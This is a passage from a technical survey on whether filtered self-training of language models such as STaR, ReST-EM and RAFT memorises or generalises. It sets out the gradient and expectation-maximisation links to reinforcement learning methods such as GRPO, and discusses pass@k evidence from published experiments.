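Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but test accuracy did not keep up. On MATH, most of the improvement in test accuracy came in the first round. PaLM 2-L, the largest model, reached about 41% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The gap between training and test accuracy widened, but test accuracy did not fall. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, which is overfitting in the usual sense. Singh and colleagues suspect that overfitting was worse on APPS because it has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

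Larger models gained at least as much as smaller ones, unlike in RFT. On the MATH test, the improvement was 5.94% for PaLM 2-S and 6.34% for PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it was 5.6% for PaLM 2-S*, a variant for programming, and 6.4% for PaLM 2-L. These differences are small. One possible reason the larger model still gained as much is that ReST-EM samples from a base model that has not been through SFT on human solutions to the same problems, so it has none to repeat. The problems are also harder, which leaves a strong model more to learn.

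The researchers grouped MATH problems by how often the base model solved them. Self-training raised accuracy in every group, including problems the base model solved less than 25% of the time, and the gains were largest on those it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The self-trained PaLM 2-L also beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, usually by the widest margin with a single attempt.

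The gains carried over to related tests. Training on MATH improved accuracy on GSM8K, and further rounds improved it again. Training on APPS improved accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems by Chen and colleagues, but later rounds lowered accuracy on both HumanEval and APPS. On the Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics, PaLM 2-L trained on MATH outscored every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. The other models came from other developers, so the comparison does not show how much of the score came from self-training.

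Singh and colleagues found no major losses on the 23 varied tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and their model trained on MATH beat the base model when prompted to reason. Huan and colleagues measured heavy losses outside mathematics after SFT on a larger model's long solutions. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but Singh and colleagues' result shows that SFT on a fixed set of answers does not always damage other abilities.

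### Model-written and human-written solutions

In the main experiments, ReST-EM beat SFT on human solutions by a wide margin, but it had up to ten solutions per problem while the human data had one. Singh and colleagues therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which PaLM 2-L had at least one correct answer. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another on one of the model's own solutions, chosen at random. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better on the test. Using many solutions per problem and three rounds of self-training increased the advantage.

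This experiment bears on the argument that self-training must memorise because it uses the SFT procedure. Both copies were trained with the same procedure, the same problems and the same number of solutions. Only the source of the solutions differed, so the source clearly affects how well SFT carries over to held-out problems. The experiment did not test changed rules like those in the card game, so it does not show whether a model's own solutions would also help there.

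Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from its own solutions because they are closer to what it would write anyway, but another of their results suggests that this is only part of the reason. The smaller PaLM 2-S also did better when trained on one solution per problem from PaLM 2-L than on human solutions, even though the PaLM 2-L solutions covered fewer problems. With several solutions per problem from PaLM 2-L, it did better than with its own solutions. They attribute this to PaLM 2-L solving more problems, which made the training set larger.

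The way human solutions are written may also make them hard to learn from. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) used comprehensive solutions that experienced mathematics competitors wrote and the researchers refined over several versions. Even so, training on solutions from a reasoning model often worked better. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, so they tend to put conclusions before the steps that support them. The style also varied within the small human-written set, which the researchers suspect made it harder to generalise from. The reasoning model was not the model being trained, so the comparison concerns distillation, but the same features could put human solutions at a disadvantage against a model's own.

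### Results on newer models

More recent experiments have repeated the basic finding. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, ran one round of STaR on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta already trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 41.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, and from 11.1% to 13.0% on average over six competition benchmarks. These tests are much harder than the training problems, so the gains are stronger evidence of generalisation than a gain on GSM8K would be. However, the six-benchmark average with 64 attempts per problem stayed at 46.3%.

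*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of subjects, including science questions. A version of STaR that continues training from the latest model beat plain SFT on all six datasets. The margin ranged from 0.6 points on judging whether one statement follows from another to 63.2 points on causal reasoning. Self-training also needed far more computation, about 90 times as much on the science questions. The paper reports each method's peak accuracy, so its results don't show whether more training would have lowered accuracy.

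In the same experiments, no version of STaR improved the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, but Qwen 2.5 3B, which is stronger at mathematics, did improve. The instruction-tuned Llama that RRV and colleagues used has the same number of parameters, so size alone does not determine whether self-training works. As with GPT-2 and addition, a model needs enough initial skill for training on its correct answers to help.

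### Few problems or repeated texts

This view depends on the claim that self-training needs enough problems, but the direct evidence for that claim is limited. The contrasting results on MATH and APPS fit it, but the two datasets differ in subject as well as size. A result from STaR is also suggestive. In the first round without hints, GPT-J could solve almost nothing except one-digit sums, and it overfitted to those when Zelikman and colleagues started with 300 training steps instead of a few dozen.

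Singh and colleagues tested the effect of the number of problems by running one round of ReST-EM on subsets of MATH. Training on only 1,000 problems already gave a large improvement, and the gains generally grew with more problems. The result was slightly worse with 4,000 problems than with 2,000, but this may be chance because each size had only one run. The experiment does not show whether training on a small set for several rounds leads to overfitting.

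A model trained on few problems usually also sees the same texts many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, separated the two effects by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions in three ways, with the same number of updates each time. He then trained each model further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The table gives percentage accuracy on 221 held-out MATH problems. The harsher training used 20 updates at three times the learning rate.

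| Self-training set | After self-training | After one pass of instructions | After harsher instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 problems, same solution about eight times | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 579 problems, a new solution at each visit | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| 4,480 problems, one solution each, seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |

Right after self-training, the held-out test showed no harm from repetition. The harm appeared only with later training, and only in the model that had seen the same solutions repeatedly. The model trained on the same 579 problems with new solutions lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating solutions rather than from the small number of problems. In the harsher test, checkpoints of the repeated-solution model saved after about one and three passes had lost very little.

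Five updates of further reasoning training also restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Sheikh had trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. When he merged the adapter into the model and trained a new one on the instructions, the ordinary pass no longer caused damage, but the harsher training still did. The loss varied between runs and sets of problems, from 12.6 to 61.1 points more than that of the model that saw each solution once.

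The base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems, so this training taught it when to reason but hardly any new mathematics. The experiment therefore can't show how many problems a model needs to learn a new skill. It does suggest that iterated RFT has an advantage over a single round with many passes, because each new round can supply new solutions to the same problems.

RRV and colleagues found that varied solutions can matter more than additional problems. They self-trained one model on 7,408 GSM8K problems with one solution each and another on 463 problems with 16 solutions each, so both had the same number of examples. To vary the solutions, they prompted the model with different approaches from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. They then trained both models with GRPO. The model self-trained on fewer problems with more approaches scored about 7% higher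 in relative terms, averaged over six benchmarks. They measured this gap only after GRPO, so it may partly reflect how well each model responded to reinforcement learning.

### More rounds

Additional rounds can help even though they increase the risk of overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that three rounds of ReST-EM on MATH reached 41.9% on the test, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. Sampling from the improved models therefore helped more than taking more samples from the base model, although the difference is small and comes from one run of each. Even with at most 100 training problems, three rounds of RFT in Chaudhry's experiment scored 3.2 points higher than one round on held-out problems, but only 0.3 points higher on out-of-distribution problems.

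The gains rarely continue for long. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran five rounds of self-training on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained for long reasoning. Each round started from the previous round's model and kept every answer with a correct final number. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

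| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| MATH-500 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 46.2 |

Accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds, much as it had with PaLM 2. It later declined, but by less than the one to two points by which it varied between repeated tests of the same model, so the decline may be noise. Part of the gain may also come from shorter answers. Zhang limited test answers to 2,048 tokens and training samples to 1,536, which could have taught a model that tended to reason at length to finish within the test limit.

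Many rounds of training do not by themselves make a model overfit. With the same problems and continued training, a stricter filter that checked each solution's arithmetic and consistency let accuracy on GSM8K rise in all five rounds, to 91.0%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 51.2%.

The plateau may also occur because the model runs out of new things to learn from. *B-STaR* (2024) found that models quickly become less able to explore different solutions over the rounds, so later training sets offer less variety. The sets also become skewed towards easy questions. Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds of STaR on the science questions, the model trained on some easy questions 10 to 13 times and on hard ones only once or twice. A plateau on the test can therefore come from repeating easy questions as well as from memorising a small set of problems.

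### Restarting from the base model or continuing

STaR restarts from the base model in every round, but Zelikman and colleagues did not report a comparison with continuing to train the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems, using PaLM 2-S*. Both versions scored about the same on APPS, the source of the training problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval. This supports the idea that continued training fits a model more closely to its training set, although the evidence comes from one model and one pair of benchmarks.

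*Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also reports better results when self-training starts from the base model. A model that started from an already fine-tuned checkpoint performed only 96% as well. The researchers suggest that earlier training had tied the model to particular patterns of reasoning.

Koh and colleagues found the opposite on small current models. Across all their experiments, continuing from the latest model gave an average accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 73.6% for restarting. Much of the difference comes from causal reasoning, where continued training reached 94.2% and restarting only 53.4%. On their other five main datasets, continued training was ahead by an average of 1.9 points. Koh and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of questions it had trained on, so their result does not contradict the finding that restarting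 helps with transfer to another benchmark.

Restarting from the original weights does not have to lose what earlier rounds achieved, because a model can regain most of it by training on the improved model's answers. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) shows this for self-training without a verifier. The researchers took a model that had trained on its own evolving answers, froze it, and used its answers to train a second copy from the original starting weights. On MATH-500, this copy came within 0.2 points of the first model, with an uncertainty of nearly two points either way, and scored 24 points higher than a copy trained on answers from the unimproved base model.

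## The view that filtered self-training is a form of reinforcement learning

A third view holds that filtered self-training and reinforcement learning (RL) are versions of one algorithm, whereas the first two treat them as different kinds of training. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the answers come from the current model, fine-tuning on the correct ones follows the same gradient, on average, as the simplest RL method. If this view is right, supervised fine-tuning can't by itself explain why a model memorises, and the explanation must lie in details such as how old the answers are, where they came from and how much weight each one gets.

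### The shared gradient

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let p be the probability that its answer passes the verifier. Then p is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is also the expected reward, which RL tries to raise. The direction that raises it fastest is its gradient, ∇p, the derivative with respect to all the model's weights:

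∇p = sum of ∇π(y) over the correct answers

Nobody can list all the correct answers, so this sum is useless as it stands. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this into the sum gives:

∇p = sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) over the correct answers

The factor π(y) is how often the model produces y, so one can estimate the sum by sampling answers from the model and averaging ∇log π(y) over them, with wrong answers counted as zero. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It is also filtered self-training, because SFT on an answer takes a step along ∇log π(y), and the filter discards wrong answers so that they contribute zero.

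This is easy to check for a model with only one weight, w, that answers correctly with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). The derivative of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. Filtered self-training uses the derivative of log p, which is 1 − p, or 0.75, but only when the answer is correct. That happens a quarter of the time, so the average update is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875.

When Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, they connected it to reinforcement learning but called it an approximation to a policy gradient. STaR uses greedy decoding, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but may bias which reasoning the model explores. It also takes many gradient steps on the same batch. Its hinted answers depart further from a policy gradient, because the model writes them in response to a different prompt from the one it trains on.

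Davis and Recht (2025) write in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL for language models looks like supervised learning on outputs from the model being trained. RL, like STaR, therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### Expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues arrive at the connection by another route, which fits methods that work in rounds. They treat the answer as a hidden variable: the developer wants a correct answer but doesn't mind which. For any distribution q over correct answers, a standard inequality gives:

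log p ≥ sum of q(y) log(π(y) / q(y))

Expectation-maximisation raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. The E-step sets q to the best distribution for the current model, which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Sampling and filtering draws from exactly this distribution. The M-step holds q fixed and changes the weights to make answers drawn from q more probable, which is SFT on the filtered answers. After an exact E-step the two sides are equal, so any increase in the right-hand side during the M-step raises log p by at least as much.

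Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.2, correct answer B with probability 0.05, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The E-step gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2. A model that fitted this distribution perfectly would always be right, but would still produce A four times as often as B.

Real models share weights between prompts and see a limited number of samples, so they fall short of this. The guarantee also covers only the training problems, and a model that had memorised A and B word for word would satisfy it. The argument therefore supports calling self-training a form of RL, but it doesn't show that what the model learns will generalise to other problems.

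In this framework, RFT is one E-step and one M-step, while RAFT alternates between them on small batches. Singh and colleagues say the key difference from standard RL is that the sampling policy stays fixed for a whole round, which takes less compute with large models.

### Training on old samples

At the first update of a round, the M-step and the policy gradient point in the same direction. Their directions then diverge because the stored answers were sampled from the old policy. Computing the policy gradient from these answers requires weighting each one by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and SFT omits this ratio. If training has raised A to 0.6 and B to 0.1, the policy gradient gives A six times as much weight as B, but SFT on the stored answers still gives it four times as much. Further passes fit the model more closely to its old correct answers.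 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that training without wrong answers favours staying near the policy that produced the samples, which limits the model's progress until it samples again.

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes the same drift as a loosening bound. The paper uses the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy that generated the data. The two sides are equal only at x = 1. The expected reward is an average of x times the reward. Replacing x with 1 + log x gives the SFT objective plus a constant, so SFT on filtered answers maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. When the trained model is three times as likely as the reference to give an answer, the bound uses 2.1 instead of 3, and when it is ten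 times as likely, the bound uses 3.3 instead of 10.

The argument assumes that the reference policy can produce every answer the trained model might produce, and that rewards are never negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. A finite set of samples satisfies the first assumption only loosely, because it contains nothing for problems the reference policy never solved. The second assumption excludes the negative weights that GRPO gives to wrong answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the lower bound as stable but loose, and a loose bound can rise while the expected reward does not.

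Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by restoring an approximate ratio as a weight on each answer. Their model reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 and did better than ordinary SFT on the same curated data. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its results were too noisy.

RL algorithms that reuse samples usually include the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when sampled, and they clip this ratio. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect of clipping when rewards are 0 or 1. With a typical limit of 0.2, a correct answer stops being reinforced once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it, and a wrong answer stops being penalised once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. SFT has no such limit, so every pass over a stored answer keeps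 pushing its probability up. This plausibly explains why repeated passes make memorisation more likely in SFT than in RL, even though the first steps agree.

### Answers from outside the model

The identity also fails when a person or a stronger model wrote the answers. For a training set with one such reference solution per prompt, *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the reward that would make a policy gradient reproduce SFT. When the model writes the exact reference solution, the reward is 1 divided by that solution's probability under the model. If the model would write it once in a million attempts, the reward is a million. Every other answer gets zero reward, even a correct one with different wording.

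This division disappears when the model trains on its own fresh answers. The model produces each answer in proportion to its probability, which cancels the division, and every correct answer has a reward of 1. SFT on outside answers therefore differs mathematically from SFT on a model's own answers, a distinction missing from the argument that "SFT memorises".

Despite the enormous reward, SFT still takes a step of ordinary size along ∇log π(y). The reward is large only because the equivalent policy gradient would hardly ever sample the solution. Wu and colleagues offer the comparison as a theoretical way to view SFT. It highlights that SFT on outside answers pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

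Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, so a token with probability 0.9 keeps most of its influence and one with probability 0.01 loses nearly all of it. They tested DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 100,000 problems and their published solutions. In a second experiment, the model answered 100,000 questions four times each, which gave about 140,000 correct answers to train on. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

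| Training | Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.9 |
| SFT | Published solutions | 18.0 |
| DFT | Published solutions | 31.6 |
| RFT | The model, sampled once | 24.0 |
| DFT | The model, sampled once | 35.4 |
| GRPO | The model, sampled throughout | 32.0 |

RFT beat SFT by six points, as expected if a model's own answers are easier to learn from. DFT did much better than either, but the theory explains this poorly. DFT added 11 points even on the model's own answers, where the distortion it is meant to correct is absent at the start. The derivation also implies weighting each solution by the probability of the whole text. When Wu and colleagues tried that with the published solutions, accuracy stayed at 15.8%, and only the token-level version worked.

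Another explanation is that DFT strengthens what the model is already confident about. Wu and colleagues found evidence of this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The mathematics scores are averages over answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so a more confident model may also score higher just by making fewer random errors. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* confirms that DFT gives a tighter bound on the RL objective than SFT, but reports that DFT is unstable on some tasks.

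### Weights on right and wrong answers

In the clips problem, two of the eight rollouts are correct. RFT gives the correct rollouts a weight of 1 and the wrong ones 0, while GRPO gives them about +1.73 and −0.58. Mroueh's general formulas are √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one.

For this prompt, GRPO's first step is on average RFT's step multiplied by 2.31. Averaged over everything the model might write, ∇log π(y) is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1. Adding the same number to every weight therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Adding 0.58 to the GRPO weights turns them into 2.31 and 0, which are RFT's weights multiplied by 2.31. Penalising wrong answers still changes how noisy each update is and what happens once the samples are out of date, so this result does not show whether failed attempts are useful.

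GRPO's original form also divides each answer's weight by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long mistakes. Ordinary SFT uses a plain sum of log-probabilities, without dividing by length.

### Weights on easy and hard prompts

The multiplier of 2.31 depends on the prompt's success rate, p, so GRPO and self-training weight prompts differently. If a developer keeps every correct answer, the expected update for a prompt is ∇p, with a weight of 1. A prompt with a success rate of 0.1 then contributes a ninth as many training texts as one with a success rate of 0.9. If the developer keeps one correct answer for each solved prompt, both contribute one text. The average of ∇log π(y) over correct answers is ∇p / p, so the weight becomes 1/p. Under GRPO, the weight is 1/√(p(1−p)).

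| What the method does | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps one correct answer per solved prompt | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

The weight of 10 assumes enough samples for the model to solve the prompt at least once. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact weight for N samples as (1 − (1−p)ᴺ) / p. At p = 0.1, this is 3.4 with four samples, 8.1 with 16 and 10 with 100. In *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), an algorithm that looks like GRPO gives the same formula, with N − 1 in place of N, as its temperature setting approaches zero.

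Actual self-training methods fall between the first two rows. With 32 samples and a cap of ten correct answers per mathematics problem, ReST-EM keeps all of the roughly three correct answers at p = 0.1, but only ten of about 29 at p = 0.9. The cap therefore also changes the objective, because it nearly triples the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one's.

Davis and Recht identify the objective each training rule maximises, in terms of p, the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. Keeping every correct answer raises the average of p across prompts. Keeping one per solved prompt approximately raises the average of log p, and GRPO approximately raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. All three averages are highest when p is 1 on every prompt, so with a flexible enough model they have the same optimum. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one, and compare the choice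 to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification.

The size of each update depends on ∇p as well as on the weight in the table, and ∇p tends to be small when the success rate p is near 0 or 1. In the one-weight model, GRPO's steps at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Keeping every correct answer gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and keeping one per solved prompt gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO therefore does not concentrate on the extremes, and only keeping one answer per solved prompt favours hard problems throughout. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO by adding up the sizes of the weights in a group, which gives the largest total when half the answers are correct.

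*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests whether that preference helps. Its method, MaxRL, averages the gradient over correct answers only, which is on-policy self-training with every solved prompt weighted equally. The practical version also subtracts the group's mean reward, so it uses wrong answers as well. Across two Qwen3 models trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. In a second experiment, a model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes. GRPO peaked after about ten passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook GRPO at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. An objective close to that of self-training can therefore do better than GRPO's, at least when the model keeps sampling new answers.

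### RAFT against GRPO

If the two families are closely related, a self-training method that samples often should perform almost as well as GRPO. Xiong and colleagues compared them on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 mathematics problems, and tuned each algorithm separately. RAFT took several update steps on each batch of correct answers, so they also built RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping. Their version of Reinforce gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over three mathematics benchmarks.

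| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | Llama-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT came within four points of GRPO, and RAFT++ came within one, so correcting for old samples closed most of the gap without using any wrong answers. Clipping was essential, since a version with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

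Xiong and colleagues then added GRPO's features to Reinforce one at a time on the Llama model to find which ones explained GRPO's advantage. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised the training reward most. Dropping prompts whose answers were all correct helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. With ±1 rewards, training on a prompt with four wrong answers makes all four less likely without indicating what should replace them. GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is therefore that it gives these prompts zero weight. Self-training with RAFT already has this advantage, because it trains only on correct answers and these prompts have none.

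One of their results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives prompts with only wrong answers a weight of zero, yet Xiong and colleagues report that it did not improve the reward and made training less stable. Their evidence here is training curves for a single model, so it is stronger support for the general claim that prompt selection matters than for any exact account of why GRPO works.

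RAFT, which samples new answers for every batch, nearly ties with GRPO, but methods that sample only once do not. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, RFT scored eight points lower than GRPO, and a 2026 comparison on equal data found a gap of 8 to 11 points. The near-tie also may not hold under changed rules or in other subjects, because all three benchmarks in Xiong and colleagues' table are mathematics tests.

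### Reducing GRPO to fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue in the opposite direction, from GRPO to SFT. RL was designed for sequences of decisions in which an action changes the situation and the learner has to work out which actions deserve credit for a later reward. Samineni and colleagues identify two assumptions that remove this difficulty for language models: the state is only the tokens written so far, and the final reward is spread evenly over all the tokens. Writing an answer then amounts to a single choice from a huge set of complete answers, a setting known as a contextual bandit.

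They then drop the penalty for straying from a reference model, assume that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limit, and split the GRPO objective into one sum over correct answers and another over wrong ones. Maximising the first sum raises the probability of correct answers, as filtered self-training does, while maximising the second lowers the probability of wrong ones. They call the whole procedure filtered iterative SFT and test it with and without the second sum. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Countdown is the arithmetic game, and the MATH-500 scores come from models trained on GSM8K.

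| Model | Test | GRPO | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 34.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

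The version with both kinds of answers usually stayed close to GRPO, but it is hardly SFT in the usual sense, because SFT never directly lowers the probability of a text. It also samples from the current model and keeps the ratio and clipping in practice, so a critic could say that Samineni and colleagues have renamed RL instead of reducing it to SFT. Besides, researchers commonly count contextual bandits as a simple case of RL. The two assumptions describe one common way of training on single answers, but they would not cover a system that gives separate rewards for intermediate steps or gets new information from its environment between actions.

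Training on correct answers alone, the version that corresponds to filtered self-training, had mixed results. It trailed GRPO by three to four points on GSM8K with both Qwen models and by 18 points on Countdown with the larger one, but beat GRPO on Countdown with the smaller one. Neither method was consistently better at transferring skills from GSM8K to harder problems. On MATH-500, GRPO lowered the 3B Llama model's accuracy from 40.8% to 34.0%, while self-training on correct answers raised it to 48.6%, but GRPO was ahead with the 1B model.

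Whether a method uses wrong answers is also a poor test of whether it is supervised. *NFT* presents a supervised method that learns from the model's own failed attempts, contrary to the assumption that only RL can do so. All these methods need some initial success. Samineni and colleagues found that the 1B Llama model, which started at zero on Countdown, stayed there whether it was trained with GRPO or either version of filtered fine-tuning.

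## The view that both methods only make the model more reliable

A fourth view holds that filtered self-training and reinforcement learning (RL) only make a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. On this view, neither method teaches the model to solve new problems, so the contrast between memorising and generalising is misplaced. The main evidence is that a base model, given enough attempts, often solves as many problems as the same model after RL, and sometimes more.

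### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested the models on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the competition sets.

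The RL models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. Two other RL models, both known for strong results on AIME 2024, started nearly 30 points ahead on that test and also lost their lead. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those and no others. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

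Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad problems and followed it over time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
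| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, though only slightly at first. The results for the other algorithms are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Across six RL algorithms and three sets of problems, the RL model scored higher than the base model at k = 256 in ten of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 1.2 points.

Memorising is still a concern on this view. In the pass@1 columns, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. RL can therefore improve a model much more on its training problems than on new ones, as Singh and colleagues found for ReST-EM. A model that becomes more reliable on new problems after practising on others has still generalised, whether or not it has gained a new ability.

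By contrast, a Qwen model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model (distillation), scored higher than its base model at every k. On this measure, SFT on another model's answers added abilities and RL did not, which is roughly the reverse of the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

### What sharpening can and cannot do

Yue and colleagues did not test filtered self-training. The case for extending this view to it rests on how the two methods change a model's probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both as the same operation, which multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rejection sampling gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0, as in the E-step of ReST-EM. In RL with a penalty for moving away from the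 starting model, the weight is exp(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.02. Exact filtering raises this to 1. RL with β = 0.25 multiplies the weight of correct answers by e⁴ (about 55), which raises the success rate to 0.53. If the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero under both methods.

An argument of this kind by Davis and Recht does not formally prove that the base model's latent ability limits what RL can achieve, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, treats it as proof. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so whether it "could already produce" an answer depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues accept this and base their argument on numbers of attempts that are practical today. The calculation also treats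 each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a harder one from one in a billion to one in ten. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, argues that RL with a curriculum can go beyond the base model in this way.

Exact reweighting never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it cannot lower pass@k. This is another problem for the view, because the losses in pass@k that Yue and colleagues measured must come from the ways training falls short of exact reweighting. For example, rare correct answers may never be sampled, and changes that help with one problem may hurt on another.

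Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse a case with no outside verifier. The score is the log-probability that the base model gives to an answer, so training pushes the model towards the answers that were already most likely. With the same kind of penalty, the best solution raises each of the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. For three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a power of 4 gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts.

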